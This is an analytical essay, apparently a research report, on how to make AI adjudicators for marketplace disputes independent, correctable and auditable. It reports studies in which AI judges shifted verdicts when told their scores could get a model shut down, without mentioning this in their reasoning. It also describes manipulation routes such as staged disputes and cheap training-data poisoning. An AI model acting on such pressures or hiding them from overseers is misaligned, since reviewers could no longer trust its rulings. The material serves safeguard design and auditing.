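Some adjudicators will be biased, and their rulings become precedents too. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) models how law develops under biased judges, using the example of a dog that bites someone. The dog's aggressiveness and the crowdedness of the place each range from 0 to 1, with every combination equally likely. Ideally, the owner pays if the two add up to at least 1.

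The first judge hears evidence only about the dog and sets a cut-off, A. Owners of dogs more aggressive than A must pay. This simple rule gives the wrong answer with probability

½[A² + (1 − A)²]

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an unbiased judge chooses 0.5, and the rule is wrong 25% of the time. A judge who favours owners might choose 0.75, which makes the rule wrong 31% of the time.

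A later judge must accept A but can distinguish the precedent by bringing in the crowdedness of the place. If B is the cut-off this judge would have chosen alone, the chance of error becomes

½[A² + (1 − A)²] × [B² + (1 − B)²]

The second bracket is never more than 1, so distinguishing never makes the rule less accurate overall. If the first judge favours owners (A = 0.75) and the second favours victims (B = 0.25), the final rule is wrong about 20% of the time. These two judges with opposite biases produce a more accurate rule than one unbiased judge could, because their rule takes account of a second fact.

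However, the second judge's bias determines who benefits from the remaining errors. In this example, nine out of ten errors go against owners. Gennaioli and Shleifer show that such biases cancel out on average, so if changing the law takes little enough effort, distinguishing improves the law even when judges are very biased. They call this the Cardozo theorem, after a judge who thought that his colleagues' eccentricities balanced out.

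The biases cancel because the model has equal numbers of judges who favour owners and judges who favour victims. AI adjudicators may not be so evenly split. If both judges favour owners (A = B = 0.75), the error rate still falls from 31% to 20%, but nine out of ten errors now favour owners. Similarly, a pool of AI models that all lean towards sellers could produce increasingly detailed rules that still favour sellers. Precedent is therefore safest when the pool contains models with different leanings, or when people who know the trade review the first holding on each question.

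### Making overruling expensive

Overruling replaces a rule without adding a new fact. In *Overruling and the instability of law* (2007), Gennaioli and Shleifer show that this can make the law swing between extremes. A judge who favours victims replaces 0.75 with 0.25, a judge who favours owners changes it back, and the rule is wrong 31% of the time throughout. In their model, a judge overrules when

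(A − B)² ≥ 2k

Here k is the personal effort a judge needs to change the law, such as extra writing and persuading colleagues. Judges with cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.25 will overrule each other whenever k is 0.125 or less. If k is higher, the first rule stays permanently, however bad it is.

A language model can write another opinion for pennies, so k is close to zero unless the rules raise it. They can do so by sending every proposal to overrule a past ruling to a larger panel. A nine-member panel that decides by simple majority would work well. If a party influences five of the 20 adjudicators in the pool, those five would hold a majority on only 0.8% of such panels.

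Requiring seven votes out of nine to overrule a precedent would be worse. Although the five influenced members could never overrule a good precedent by themselves, they could protect a bad one whenever at least three of them were on the panel, which would happen about 40% of the time.

Gennaioli and Shleifer also found that parties may appeal against a good rule if they expect a sympathetic court. Software should therefore draw the larger panel only after someone requests it, and nobody should be able to raise the same question again for perhaps a year unless new facts emerge.

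### Parties that choose which cases get a ruling

A party can shape precedent without influencing any adjudicator. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) divided litigants into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and repeat players, such as insurance companies. Both care about winning the case at hand, but a repeat player also cares about the resulting rule, so it can settle cases likely to produce an unfavorable rule and fight those likely to produce a favorable one.

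Suppose a hotel chain faces 100 disputes over vague orders and the buyers deserve to win 50. The chain settles 40 of those 50 at $175 each, for $7,000. Panels then rule correctly on the other 60, and the chain wins 50 of them, or 83%. A later panel searching the collection finds mostly reasons why buyers should lose. Stone's protocol makes this easy, because a withdrawn complaint never produces a ruling. The chain would only need to pay the refund and whatever part of the filing fee the buyer loses by withdrawing.

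Galanter called the essay speculative, but it includes some telling examples. Car manufacturers could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a dealer's claim they could have settled for $10,000, because they wanted a favourable reading of a new law. The US government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs. But the government won about 70% of its appeals, hardly more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general, so its selectiveness may not have achieved much.

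Later research supports the broader claim. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* reports that many studies have confirmed repeat players' relative success, though most only compared organisations with individuals. Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, traces the mechanism in rulings on an American family and medical leave law and explains how early opinions might influence later ones. Gertner (2012), in *Losers' Rules*, applies the argument to job discrimination, where employers have good reason to settle strong claims and litigate weak ones.

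AI adjudicators allow a remedy that would be too expensive in human courts. Software could pick one complaint in 20 at random, as soon as it is filed, as a possible precedent. If the parties settle, they keep their settlement, but a panel still decides the case on the evidence and publishes the ruling without names. Each ruling would cost very little at the $5 that Stone's arbitrators would earn from the Portland case. The chain could no longer keep its losing cases out of the collection, because only randomly chosen cases would enter it.

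Some of these rulings would be based on little evidence, because buyers who settled early may not have submitted much. A buyers' organisation could supply the missing arguments.

### Errors that spread and disputes that nobody had

An early mistake can look like settled law after 50 later panels cite it, even though panels that simply followed the ruling add no independent support. A holding could therefore remain a suggestion until, say, three panels from different operators have reached it in the views they record before reading earlier rulings, and then become binding. Models that share habits may still make the same mistake three times, so human experts should also review a random sample of new holdings.

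A party could also invent disputes. Suppose a seller secretly sets up its own buyer and stages complaints over $10 sales. Under Stone's fee rules, each complaint costs $1 to file, and a buyer who wins gets the dollar back. The purchase price only moves between the seller's own accounts. A staged ruling can therefore cost as little as the arbitrators' minimum fee of 50 cents, or $500 for a thousand rulings, plus payment processing. Under Stone's limit on complaints, one buyer would need 200,000 transactions in 30 days to file a thousand, but the seller could spread the complaints over many buyers.

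Planting false material in a model's training data can be just as cheap. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* quotes a speaker who cited research suggesting that $60 spent on expired web domains could be enough.

Flooding the collection with copies of a ruling achieves nothing if the index lists each holding once, with links to the rulings behind it. The greater danger is that a seller stages a single dispute in which a fake buyer argues badly on purpose, and the panel adopts a rule that favours sellers. Random selection makes this harder, since the seller would have to stage about 20 disputes for each one that entered the collection. The three panels needed to make a holding binding should also hear cases between parties with different owners.

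Whoever controls the index can influence decisions without deleting any rulings. If the search tool ranks the London ruling fifth and the panel reads only four, the panel will miss it even though it is public. Numbering the rulings consecutively would reveal deletions but not a biased ranking. The keeper should therefore publish the search software, fix its version for the adjudicator's term, and let anyone download the whole collection. Each side could then run its own search and add rulings the official one missed. A small buyer would need free software to do this.

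### Fixing the order form instead

Some disputes are better addressed by improving the order template than by setting a precedent. If the template had required a state and a country, neither the Portland nor the London dispute would have happened. Stone's protocol already lets an order include checks that software can run on what the agent delivers. Ruan's framework goes further by having a separate political body change the rules for every agent in response to incidents.

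*Standardized Enforcement* (Gennaioli, Perotti and Ponzetto, 2014) models this choice for contracts. When judges are biased, a standard contract distorts enforcement less than reliance on precedents does, which increases trade. But it also crowds out more open-ended contracts, so the law develops more slowly.

Slower development does almost no harm when the gap is as simple as a missing state. The board of buyers, sellers and outside experts could review the holdings that panels cite most often and turn the simplest into required fields on the form. SwarmSync or a hotel chain shouldn't do this alone, because whoever writes the form settles disputes before any adjudicator sees them. Precedents would still govern questions that no field can capture, such as whether a room advertised as quiet was quiet enough.

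## Deciding how much independence to grant and who can correct the adjudicator

Outside appointment, a fixed term, pooled pay and binding precedent all make an adjudicator harder to influence, but also harder to correct. If a protected pool of models keeps misreading vague orders, the buyers it wrongs can't get the models replaced by complaining, any more than the hotel chain can. Geyh (2008), in *Methods of judicial selection & their impact on judicial independence*, notes that lawyers value independence as a means to other ends, such as due process and the rule of law. A designer therefore needs some idea of what independence achieves before deciding how much to grant.

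### What independence buys across countries

Feld and Voigt (2003), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence*, scored the formal and actual independence of courts and compared each with economic growth in 57 countries. Faster growth was associated with actual independence but not with formal independence. They argue that a government strong enough to protect property can also seize it, so people believe its promise not to, and invest, when a court can hold it to that promise.

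Voigt, Gutmann and Feld (2014), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On*, repeated the test using the growth of 104 countries from 1990 to 2008. The formal score combines 12 features of the written law, such as who appoints the judges of the highest court. The actual score combines eight facts about what happened to that court between 1970 and 2010, such as how long judges served and whether the government dismissed any of them early. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.01).

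A country at the top of the scale for actual independence would be expected to grow 1.3 percentage points a year faster than one at the bottom. A more realistic improvement of one standard deviation was associated with growth 0.3 points a year faster, which would leave average income about 5% higher after 18 years. Formal independence again had no detectable effect. Actual independence also seemed to work best alongside other restraints. Voigt and colleagues predicted a benefit in countries that scored at least 3 on a measure of political checks and balances, and the predicted benefit grew with the score.

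*Judicial Checks and Balances* (La Porta, López-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2004) found that formal rules did matter, though for economic freedom rather than growth. Its index for 71 countries covers the tenure of two kinds of senior judge and whether past rulings are a source of law. The index includes precedent because it limits a ruler's power to steer a particular case. After the study controlled for income, geography and ethnic division, countries with the most independent courts scored 1.9 points higher on a five-point scale of property rights than those with the least independent courts, and required about six fewer steps to start a business. The results also held among 43 former colonies, many of which inherited their legal systems, and among 44 countries that hadn't changed their constitutions since 1980. This makes it less likely that economic freedom produced the independent courts.

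In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, Melton and Ginsburg found that only the rules on selecting and removing judges increased actual independence, and that these rules worked in combination. This helps explain why a long list of formal protections can look useless. The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions checked the executive. Jackson, in *Packages of judicial independence*, also treats selection, tenure and removal as parts of one package.

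An index that gives protections equal weight and adds them up, as Feld and Voigt's does, can hide such a combination. For example, an outside board might select the AI adjudicators while their operator can swap the models overnight. If selection scores 1 and removal scores 0, adding the scores gives 1 out of 2, while multiplying them gives 0. Zero is more accurate because the operator can undo the board's choice.

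### Why these comparisons can't set the level

The score for actual independence covers some of the same years as the growth figures. If a slump led a government to dismiss its judges, dependent courts could appear to have caused it. Voigt and colleagues also acknowledge that a docile court can score well, because a dictator who fills it with relatives has no reason to dismiss them. Iran scored 0.93 out of 1 and Denmark 0.65. Iran's score rested on only three of the eight facts, but the link with growth became slightly stronger without the countries that had so little data.

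Other features of courts may matter as much. In *Access to justice and economic development*, Deseau, Levai and Schmiegelow (2025) used data from 1970 to 2019 and a method meant to separate cause from effect. They found that more judges per person increased economic growth. An earlier review, *Judicial Reform* (2003), concluded that extra resources and easier access did little for courts' performance, while accountability, competition and choice helped most, though it still considered independence important. Designers should be careful about applying the finding on competition, because competition among arbitrators for brokerage firms' approval seems to have lowered investors' awards.

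Even a perfect estimate of how much independent courts benefit countries wouldn't carry over directly to AI adjudicators, because much of that benefit comes from restraining governments. But Voigt and colleagues argue that impartial courts also make private contracts cheaper, so hotels and buyers might trade more if they trusted the adjudicator, though nobody has measured how much more.

La Porta and colleagues also describe a drawback of independence, drawing on a theory by Glaeser and Shleifer. Private people can more easily bribe or threaten judges whom the king doesn't control. On this account, medieval England was peaceful enough to risk having independent judges, while France was more violent and kept its judges under royal control. An AI adjudicator that nobody supervises has a similar weakness, because a party that finds a way to manipulate it can keep doing so.

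### Reversing rulings in a simulated town

Researchers can deliberately corrupt a simulated court and observe the response. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the language model DeepSeek-Chat play a company, its three workers, and the courts and lawmakers of an isolated town. The company tried to increase its profit, for example by cutting wages, and the workers could negotiate, sue, strike or damage property. The town started without laws, and the lawmakers added them as disputes arose. Each run covered four months, and every agent acted twice a month. In the corrupt version, any ruling or law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour.

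Workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run in the corrupt town and 7 in the honest one. The company filed more in the corrupt town, 4.3 compared with 0.8, and used the courts to suppress the workers. The workers' welfare was similar in both towns for the first month and then diverged. In the corrupt town, they turned to protest and sabotage.

Wang and colleagues ran each version only six times. The increase in the company's lawsuits is unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop like the one in the workers' lawsuits would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The corruption affected both laws and rulings, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a biased judge. Because one model played every role, the results may reflect accounts of corrupt courts in its training data more than how trading agents would behave. The results still suggest that a designer shouldn't take few complaints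 as a sign of satisfaction, since buyers who expect to lose may stop complaining.

### Pandering and uncorrectable mistakes

The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole modelled the choice between removable and unremovable officials in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004). An official chooses between two actions and knows which is right, while the public knows only which is more likely to be right. Some officials share the public's aims, and the others prefer the wrong action. After one term, the public can replace a removable official, without having learned whether the first decision was right.

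Suppose the popular ruling is right 70% of the time. The table shows how often the official would rule correctly in each of two terms.

| Type of official | 80% chance of sharing the public's aims | 60% chance of sharing the public's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Can't be removed | 80%, then 80% | 60%, then 60% |
| Removable and desperate to stay | 70%, then 80% | 70%, then 60% |
| Removable but cares more about the ruling | 80%, then 86% | 60%, then 70% |

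An official who is desperate to stay in office always makes the popular ruling in the first term. This pandering is worse than independence if the official is probably good, and better if the official is less reliable than public opinion. The public also learns nothing about the official, because good and bad officials rule alike. In the last row, officials follow their own views, and the public removes those who make the unpopular choice. Bad officials are more likely to be removed (70%) than good ones (30%), so rulings improve in the second term.

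For an AI adjudicator, the official is the operator, and the public is whoever can remove it. If the hotel chain has that power, the popular ruling is the one hotels like, which may be right much less than 70% of the time. The chance that the AI shares the right aims is also uncertain, especially if AIs from every developer have learned the same bias towards sellers. Bad officials in the theoretical model are worse than most real ones, since a biased adjudicator will still get many easy cases right.

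Maskin and Tirole's argument for unremovable officials is strongest when the public knows little about the question and learns slowly whether a decision was right. The secret test disputes could reveal errors sooner. If a neutral board can remove an operator for errors on these disputes, which have settled answers, the operator keeps its job by ruling correctly rather than by pandering. The board would still have to rely on the experts who settled those answers.

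### Whether tribunals should depend on the parties

In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005), John Yoo and Eric Posner, who later tested GPT-4o as a judge, argued for dependent tribunals, whose members the disputing states control, for example by appointing them for a single case. They reasoned that these members want to satisfy both states, so they keep to what the states agreed. Judges with secure posts can pursue their own ideals, and governments may respond by ignoring their rulings or taking disputes elsewhere. Posner and Yoo compared how much states used various tribunals and complied with their rulings, and concluded that independence didn't make tribunals more effective. They treated Europe's courts as a special case because European states are so closely integrated.

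Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied in *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005). They disputed the choice of tribunals and the measures of success, and asked why governments kept creating independent tribunals if dependent ones served them better. Compliance is a weak measure, because a tribunal can achieve it by never ordering a loser to give more than it would have given anyway. Helfer and Slaughter argue that independence makes states' promises to one another more believable, and that states limit the risk through other legal and political controls, an arrangement they call constrained independence.

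Posner and Yoo's argument works best when both parties have equal influence over the tribunal. Two large travel companies with hundreds of disputes between them could reasonably choose and dismiss their adjudicator jointly. A buyer with one dispute lacks that influence, so an adjudicator that depended on the parties would in practice depend on the hotel chain. Voluntary compliance also matters less when the price is already in escrow, although hotels can still leave the system.

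Constrained independence suits a large marketplace better. The adjudicator decides each case without outside direction, but people decide which kinds of cases it hears, how much money it can move, and when its authority ends.

### Independence, accountability and transparency

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that the designers of an international court can give it only two of three properties: independence, accountability and transparency (summarised in Hermansen and Naurin, *Holding Judges To Account*, 2022). Accountability means that states decide whether a judge gets another term, and transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted. If a court has both, governments can punish judges for their votes, so the judges lose their independence. In 2014, 17 of 24 active international courts had renewable terms, and most courts with such terms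 keep individual votes secret.

Keeping votes secret would be a poor choice for AI adjudicators. A hotel chain can use its old disputes to estimate how a model votes, even if the panel publishes only a single ruling. Secret votes didn't keep politics out of reappointments at the EU's Court of Justice either. Hermansen and Naurin argue that secrecy gives whoever first appoints a judge more reason to screen candidates carefully, because they can't monitor the judge later. A chain with a say in appointments would also test candidates harder. Secrecy would also prevent buyers from seeing the votes they need to spot a biased panel member.

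It makes more sense to publish the votes and give up reappointment by the parties. In Dunoff and Pollack's argument, judges answer to states that may also appear before them. An AI adjudicator's operator can answer to someone else, such as a board that renews the operator's contract based on the adjudicator's accuracy on test disputes. This avoids the trilemma only if the board is neutral. If hotels control it, they can use the published votes to decide which operators to drop.

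### Four ways for people to correct an adjudicator

An independent adjudicator doesn't need protection from correction by people who have no stake in the dispute. Those people need some power to correct it, because a model could repeat one mistake in thousands of cases.

| Form of correction | What it can put right | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human appeal | A wrong ruling | Errors that nobody appeals |
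| Suspension by a neutral body | A fault that is still causing errors | Rulings already made |
| Limit on the size of a case | Large losses from a single ruling | Small losses repeated many times |
| Expiry by default | An adjudicator that nobody is checking | Errors before the expiry date |

The four work best together, but each also gives a party a new way to influence the outcome.

**Human appeal** leaves the adjudicator in place and changes only the ruling. It can bias outcomes towards parties who appeal more often, even if both the adjudicator and the people hearing appeals are fair. Suppose an AI adjudicator makes 500 errors against a hotel chain and 500 against buyers. The chain's lawyers appeal all 500 of theirs, while buyers, who have less time and money, appeal only 50. If the human panel corrects 80% of the errors it sees, 100 errors against the chain remain, compared with 460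 against buyers.

Lower costs for buyers would help. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, workers had to pay $200 and miss work to file a lawsuit. Their welfare averaged 69.6, compared with 74.7 when suing was free. Wang and colleagues suggest subsidies for people in this position. A buyers' organisation could also file appeals for its members. People should review a random sample of rulings that nobody appealed, because appeals alone would give a misleading picture of the adjudicator's errors.

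The human panel must also be independent of the operator. If the operator's staff hear the appeals, a chain that can't influence the model may still be able to influence them. The panel should publish its reasons and follow the same precedents as the AI panels, so that an appeal doesn't become a private request for an exception.

Suspension has to be fast, but requiring several people to order it makes it harder for a party to misuse. Suppose an oversight board has nine members and each has a 10% chance of being under a party's influence. If any member can suspend the adjudicator alone, there is a 61% chance that an influenced member can do so. Requiring two members lowers the chance that influenced members can act by themselves to 23%, and requiring three lowers it to 5%. Three members can usually agree within hours, so the requirement adds little delay.

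A party might want a suspension just to delay a ruling it expects to lose, so a suspended model's open cases should move at once to a reserve adjudicator drawn at random. The board should also have to suspend a model from all cases of a given kind or from none of them. Otherwise, it could use a suspension to choose who decides a particular case.

Suspension is harder if the operator has gone bankrupt or is out of reach abroad. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest that a court could seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software, as maritime law lets a court arrest a ship when its owner is hard to pursue. This would work for an adjudicator only if it had a registered identity and money that a court could reach. A hotel might also ask for an arrest to stop a case it was losing, so the court should require evidence of a fault in the adjudicator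 beyond the disputed ruling itself.

**A limit on case size** reduces the harm from a single mistake. Stone's protocol, for example, sends disputes above $1,000 to human panels. But if a model wrongly denies a $175 refund in 3% of a chain's 20,000 annual disputes, buyers lose $105,000 a year, though no single ruling looks serious. The designer can also limit the total value that one version of the model may decide before people review a sample of its rulings.

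A seller that prefers the AI panel could split a $3,000 contract into three orders to stay under the limit, and a buyer who prefers human judges could inflate a claim to exceed it. To prevent both, the limit should apply to the combined price of linked orders at the time of the deal, not to the amount claimed later.

**Expiry by default** ends the adjudicator's authority on a set date unless people vote to renew it. This protects against neglect, because an adjudicator that nobody has checked can't continue automatically. Unlike a fixed term, which ends one model's service, it can end the use of AI adjudicators altogether.

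A party may prefer to let the adjudicator's authority lapse. If disputes would then go back to the hotel chain's own complaints department, the chain's allies on the board could refuse to renew that authority, much as the United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments. Disputes should instead go to a human panel that the common fund has already paid for. Neither side would then gain an easy win from a lapse, although a side that expects the panel to favour it may still try to cause one.

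### When the overseer owns one of the agents

People usually want the owner of an AI agent to be able to stop and correct it. When the agent is an adjudicator, this can give one party to a dispute control over the adjudicator. Suppose the founder of a travel marketplace chairs its oversight board and also owns a booking agent that booked the wrong city for a customer, who now wants a refund. Barring the founder from hearing the case isn't enough, because the founder could still suspend the adjudicator the day before its ruling, lower the limit on the size of disputes it can decide so that this one goes to a friend on the human panel, or let its authority expire.

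Recusal therefore has to cover every power over the adjudicator, including the power to do nothing when a renewal is due. AgentCity's human adjudicators must step aside when records link them to an agent on the job, but the founder's interest could be less direct. The founder should also stay out of a dispute between two strangers if the decision might set a precedent for every booking agent, including the founder's.

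The founder can keep full control over the booking agent, because ordering it to stop taking bookings or concede the dispute doesn't influence the adjudicator. This separation lets owners correct their own agents without gaining any power over adjudicators.

If most people eventually own trading agents, a rule that excludes all owners would leave few people to serve on the board. The board should then exclude only people with a stake in the dispute or in the rule it might create. It could include equal numbers of people who mostly buy and people who mostly sell, and require votes from both groups before it changes anything. Changes should apply only to later transactions, because a member who doesn't know which future disputes will matter has less opportunity to help a friend.

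### The case for keeping adjudication human

The simplest way to keep people in control is to let them decide the disputes. Human judges can face personal consequences for taking a bribe, and losing parties may accept a ruling more readily from someone who can answer for it. The law sometimes requires a human adjudicator. In France, for example, only a natural person can serve as an arbitrator in domestic arbitration.

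Human judges' independence is also easier to protect because nobody can copy them. A hotel chain can study a judge's past rulings, but it can't privately test its arguments on a copy of the judge. And an attacker trying to corrupt 50 human judges has to approach 50 people, any of whom might report the attempt, while a single change to a model's instructions can affect every case the model decides.

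Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears. If a person spends half an hour on each of a chain's 20,000 annual disputes, the work takes 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. At $40 an hour, each ruling costs $20, compared with the $5 that Stone's AI arbitrators would earn from the Portland booking. The table shows how much more accurate people would have to be for accuracy alone to justify the extra $15, if a wrong ruling misallocates 70% of the price.

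| Price in dispute | Money a wrong ruling misallocates | Reduction in errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $28 | 54 percentage points |
| $250 | $175 | 9 percentage points |
| $1,000 | $700 | 2 percentage points |

Nobody knows whether people would be that much more accurate. In the experiment about which jurisdiction's law applied, models made fewer mistakes than judges. People may do better when a strict reading of the rules would be unjust, as the war crimes experiment suggests. People aren't automatically more independent, either. The Pennsylvania judges, securities arbitrators and Gujarat auditors all appear to have responded to whoever controlled their jobs or pay.

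On these figures, human adjudicators make sense for large disputes and AI for very small ones, which might otherwise get no hearing. For disputes in between, people could decide the first few on each new question, and AI panels could then apply those precedents. At the same rate, two hundred human rulings a year would cost $4,000, or 20 cents per dispute when spread across all the chain's disputes.

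## Testing whether an adjudicator is independent in practice

Whether a marketplace uses AI panels for most of its disputes or only the smallest, its users need evidence that the protections work in practice. An outside auditor, paid from the common fund, could collect it as follows:

1. Before launch, submit pairs of disputes that differ only in who the parties are, and count the rulings that change.
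2. Submit the same disputes again, changing only who pays the adjudicator or who can replace it.
3. Check whether the adjudicator makes the same mistakes as the parties' agents.
4. Ask someone without permission to try to change the adjudicator's instructions.
5. After launch, monitor the rulings and have other judges rehear a random sample.

An adjudicator could pass the party-swap test even if a hotel chain owned it, so the auditor also has to test who can influence it. The auditor should publish a fingerprint of the test cases and the pass marks before the first run, so nobody can later drop a test the adjudicator failed.

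### Swapping the parties

In one copy of the Portland file, a large chain owns the hotel, and in the other, the owner is a family with no other hotels. If the buyer gets 70% back from the family but only 40% from the chain, the owner's identity has affected the ruling. The auditor can swap the developers of the two sides' agents in the same way, or make the adjudicator's operator a shareholder in the hotel.

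Some rulings will change by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original prompt to their AI judges twice. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on a plain repeat from the share that changed when they added a cue. If a swap changes 40 of 500 rulings (8%) and a repeat changes 25 (5%), the excess is 3 percentage points.

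A judge counted as biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lay above 5%, and as unbiased only if the whole interval lay below 5%. Any other result counted as unclear. This rule prevents an erratic adjudicator from passing by default. One judge, Solar Decide, changed about a tenth of its verdicts on some repeats, and seven of its twelve results were unclear.

These judges compared answers to questions, so we can only infer how they would handle disputes, but the results on names are encouraging. Crediting the worse answer to a famous model biased none of the five language models from 2026, but it biased three of eight typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

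Lukassen and colleagues also added notes saying, for example, that one answer came from a refugee. These changed no more verdicts than a neutral note about a software engineer. Without the neutral note, the researchers might have mistaken the effect of any extra sentence for prejudice. An auditor needs a similar control, such as a line saying that the hotel has repainted its lobby.

The test should include many close cases. In most tests of the typed decision models, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%.

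Swapping one chain for another would not reveal a bias towards companies in general. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on what counts as reasonable in legal scenarios and found that the models' answers tended to favour governments and corporations. Some pairs should therefore replace the company with an individual. Prestige may matter less, since *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that high status swayed models less than it swayed people.

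A small test can easily miss a bias, so finding none doesn't show that none exists. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, ran one on an AI assistant that checks debt-collection files for a Los Angeles court. They ran each of 155 real files eight times, with defendants' names that suggested different races and genders. The differences in the assistant's accuracy were all within two percentage points.

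Equal accuracy across groups is too weak a standard for an adjudicator, because one that wrongly refunded one group as often as it wrongly refused another would be equally accurate for both. The auditor should compare how often each group wins. The assistant also checked facts, such as the date of a last payment, which leaves less room for bias than interpreting a vague order.

### Working out how many cases to run

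Of the 99 rulings in the Lemon test that Wolters Kluwer published, 11 changed between versions of Claude, ten of them in the company's favour. If the new version had no lean relative to the old one, each change would be like a coin toss. Eleven tosses have 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely outcomes. In one of these the customer gains nothing, and in 11 the customer gains exactly one ruling. Adding the 12 equally lopsided outcomes in the customer's favour gives

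p = 24 / 2,048 ≈ 0.012

This is an exact sign test, which excludes the 88 unchanged rulings. A small p-value makes random noise an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be innocent, such as the newer version's stricter burden of proof.

Suppose the auditor doesn't pair the cases and instead compares one group of disputes that names the chain with a different group that names the family. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hotel's win rate from 50% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs

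n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

That makes more than 3,100 disputes. So many are needed because disputes vary in strength, and one group may happen to contain stronger cases. Pairing compares each dispute with itself, so differences in strength cancel out and only the changed rulings add noise. The number of pairs needed to detect the same five-point rise depends on how many rulings change.

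| Rulings that change within a pair | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 11%, as in the Lemon test | 340 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 50%, as if the two rulings were unrelated | 1,570 |

At $5 a ruling, 340 pairs would cost $3,400. Showing that a bias is small takes more pairs. If the ruling changes in 11% of pairs, the auditor needs about 2,350 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that a neutral adjudicator's lean is under two points. The extra cost may be worthwhile, because a two-point lean would amount to 400 rulings a year for a chain with 20,000 annual disputes.

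### Changing who has power over the adjudicator

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges decide whether 1,520 answers were safe. In some runs, a short note told the judge that low scores would get the model being judged retrained or shut down, or that high scores would get it widely released. With a note, the judges called answers unsafe about two to four percentage points less often on average. The largest drop was from 33.1% to 23.3%.

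A keyword search of 4,560 records of one judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed their effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) checks for this by labelling an answer as the work of, say, an expert, then recording whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the label.

The largest shift probably overstates the danger. On another set of questions, the same judge and note produced a 2.4-point change in the opposite direction. The note about wide release also made judges more lenient, although it gave them a reason to be careful. Gupta and colleagues didn't test a neutral note, so any text headed "important context" might have had some effect.

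Their notes described what would happen to the judged model. An auditor of adjudicators needs notes about the adjudicator itself. The auditor can prepare four versions of each file: one with no note, one with a neutral note about server maintenance, one with a note that hotels will decide whether to renew the adjudicator, and one with a note that buyers will decide. Different rulings in the hotel and buyer versions would show that the model responds to whoever has power over it. The auditor can then repeat the test with notes about who pays.

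These notes test only the model, not the operator's choice of which version to release. The operator should therefore have to keep the versions it rejects so that the auditor can run them on the same disputes. If an operator picked at random from ten versions each time, it would have a 10% chance of releasing the one that most favours hotels, and a one in 10,000 chance of doing so four times in a row.

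### Looking for shared mistakes

An adjudicator and a party's agent may agree because both are right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree at least 81% of the time. Agreement alone therefore proves neither dependence nor independence. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks at errors instead, because a question usually has one right answer but many wrong ones.

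For each pair of models, they use the other models' results to estimate how hard each question is, and then how often each of the two should fail at that difficulty. If each should fail an easy question 10% of the time, independent models would both fail it 1% of the time. The behavioural entanglement index measures how far shared failures exceed this:

BEI = average of a × (Y₁Y₂ − p₁p₂)

Y is 1 if a model fails the question and 0 if it doesn't, and p is its expected failure rate. The weight a is the share of other models that answered correctly, so a shared failure counts for more on an easy question. A companion measure, cumulative information gain, checks whether two models that both fail choose the same wrong answer unusually often. With nine equally likely wrong answers, two independent models that both fail would match 11% of the time.

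Kuai and colleagues measured shared errors among 18 models from six families on biology and psychology questions, then had three of the models judge answers to law and business questions. The more errors a judge shared with a model, the more often its approvals of that model's answers were mistaken. The rank correlation was 0.51 for the entanglement index and 0.52 for the companion measure, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a separate mathematics test. An ordinary correlation between the models' errors barely predicted mistaken approvals (0.06). Models from different companies also shared some errors, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

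Model weakness may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the link. A weak model gives every judge more wrong answers to approve, and it also has more errors to share. The entanglement index's result on mathematics also lost statistical significance when Kuai and colleagues squared the weight.

In the same study, giving less influence to judges that shared errors with one another or with the model under review raised a three-judge panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%. Weighting judges by past accuracy alone raised it to 88.1%, so the framework looks more useful for spotting risky pairings than for improving votes.

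An auditor could give the secret test disputes to the adjudicator and the most popular booking agents. If the adjudicator and an agent both interpret "Portland" as the city in Maine when nearly every other model picks the one in Oregon, the software that assigns cases can avoid giving that agent's disputes to that adjudicator.

### Putting a limit on a measured bias

Bias-bounded evaluation tries to limit the effect of a bias without finding its cause. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, designed it for judges that give numerical scores. The method makes altered copies of a fixed set of cases, for example by changing the formatting of one answer, and measures the typical change in the scores, Δ. It then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. The result satisfies

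Pr(change in the scores > τ) ≤ δ

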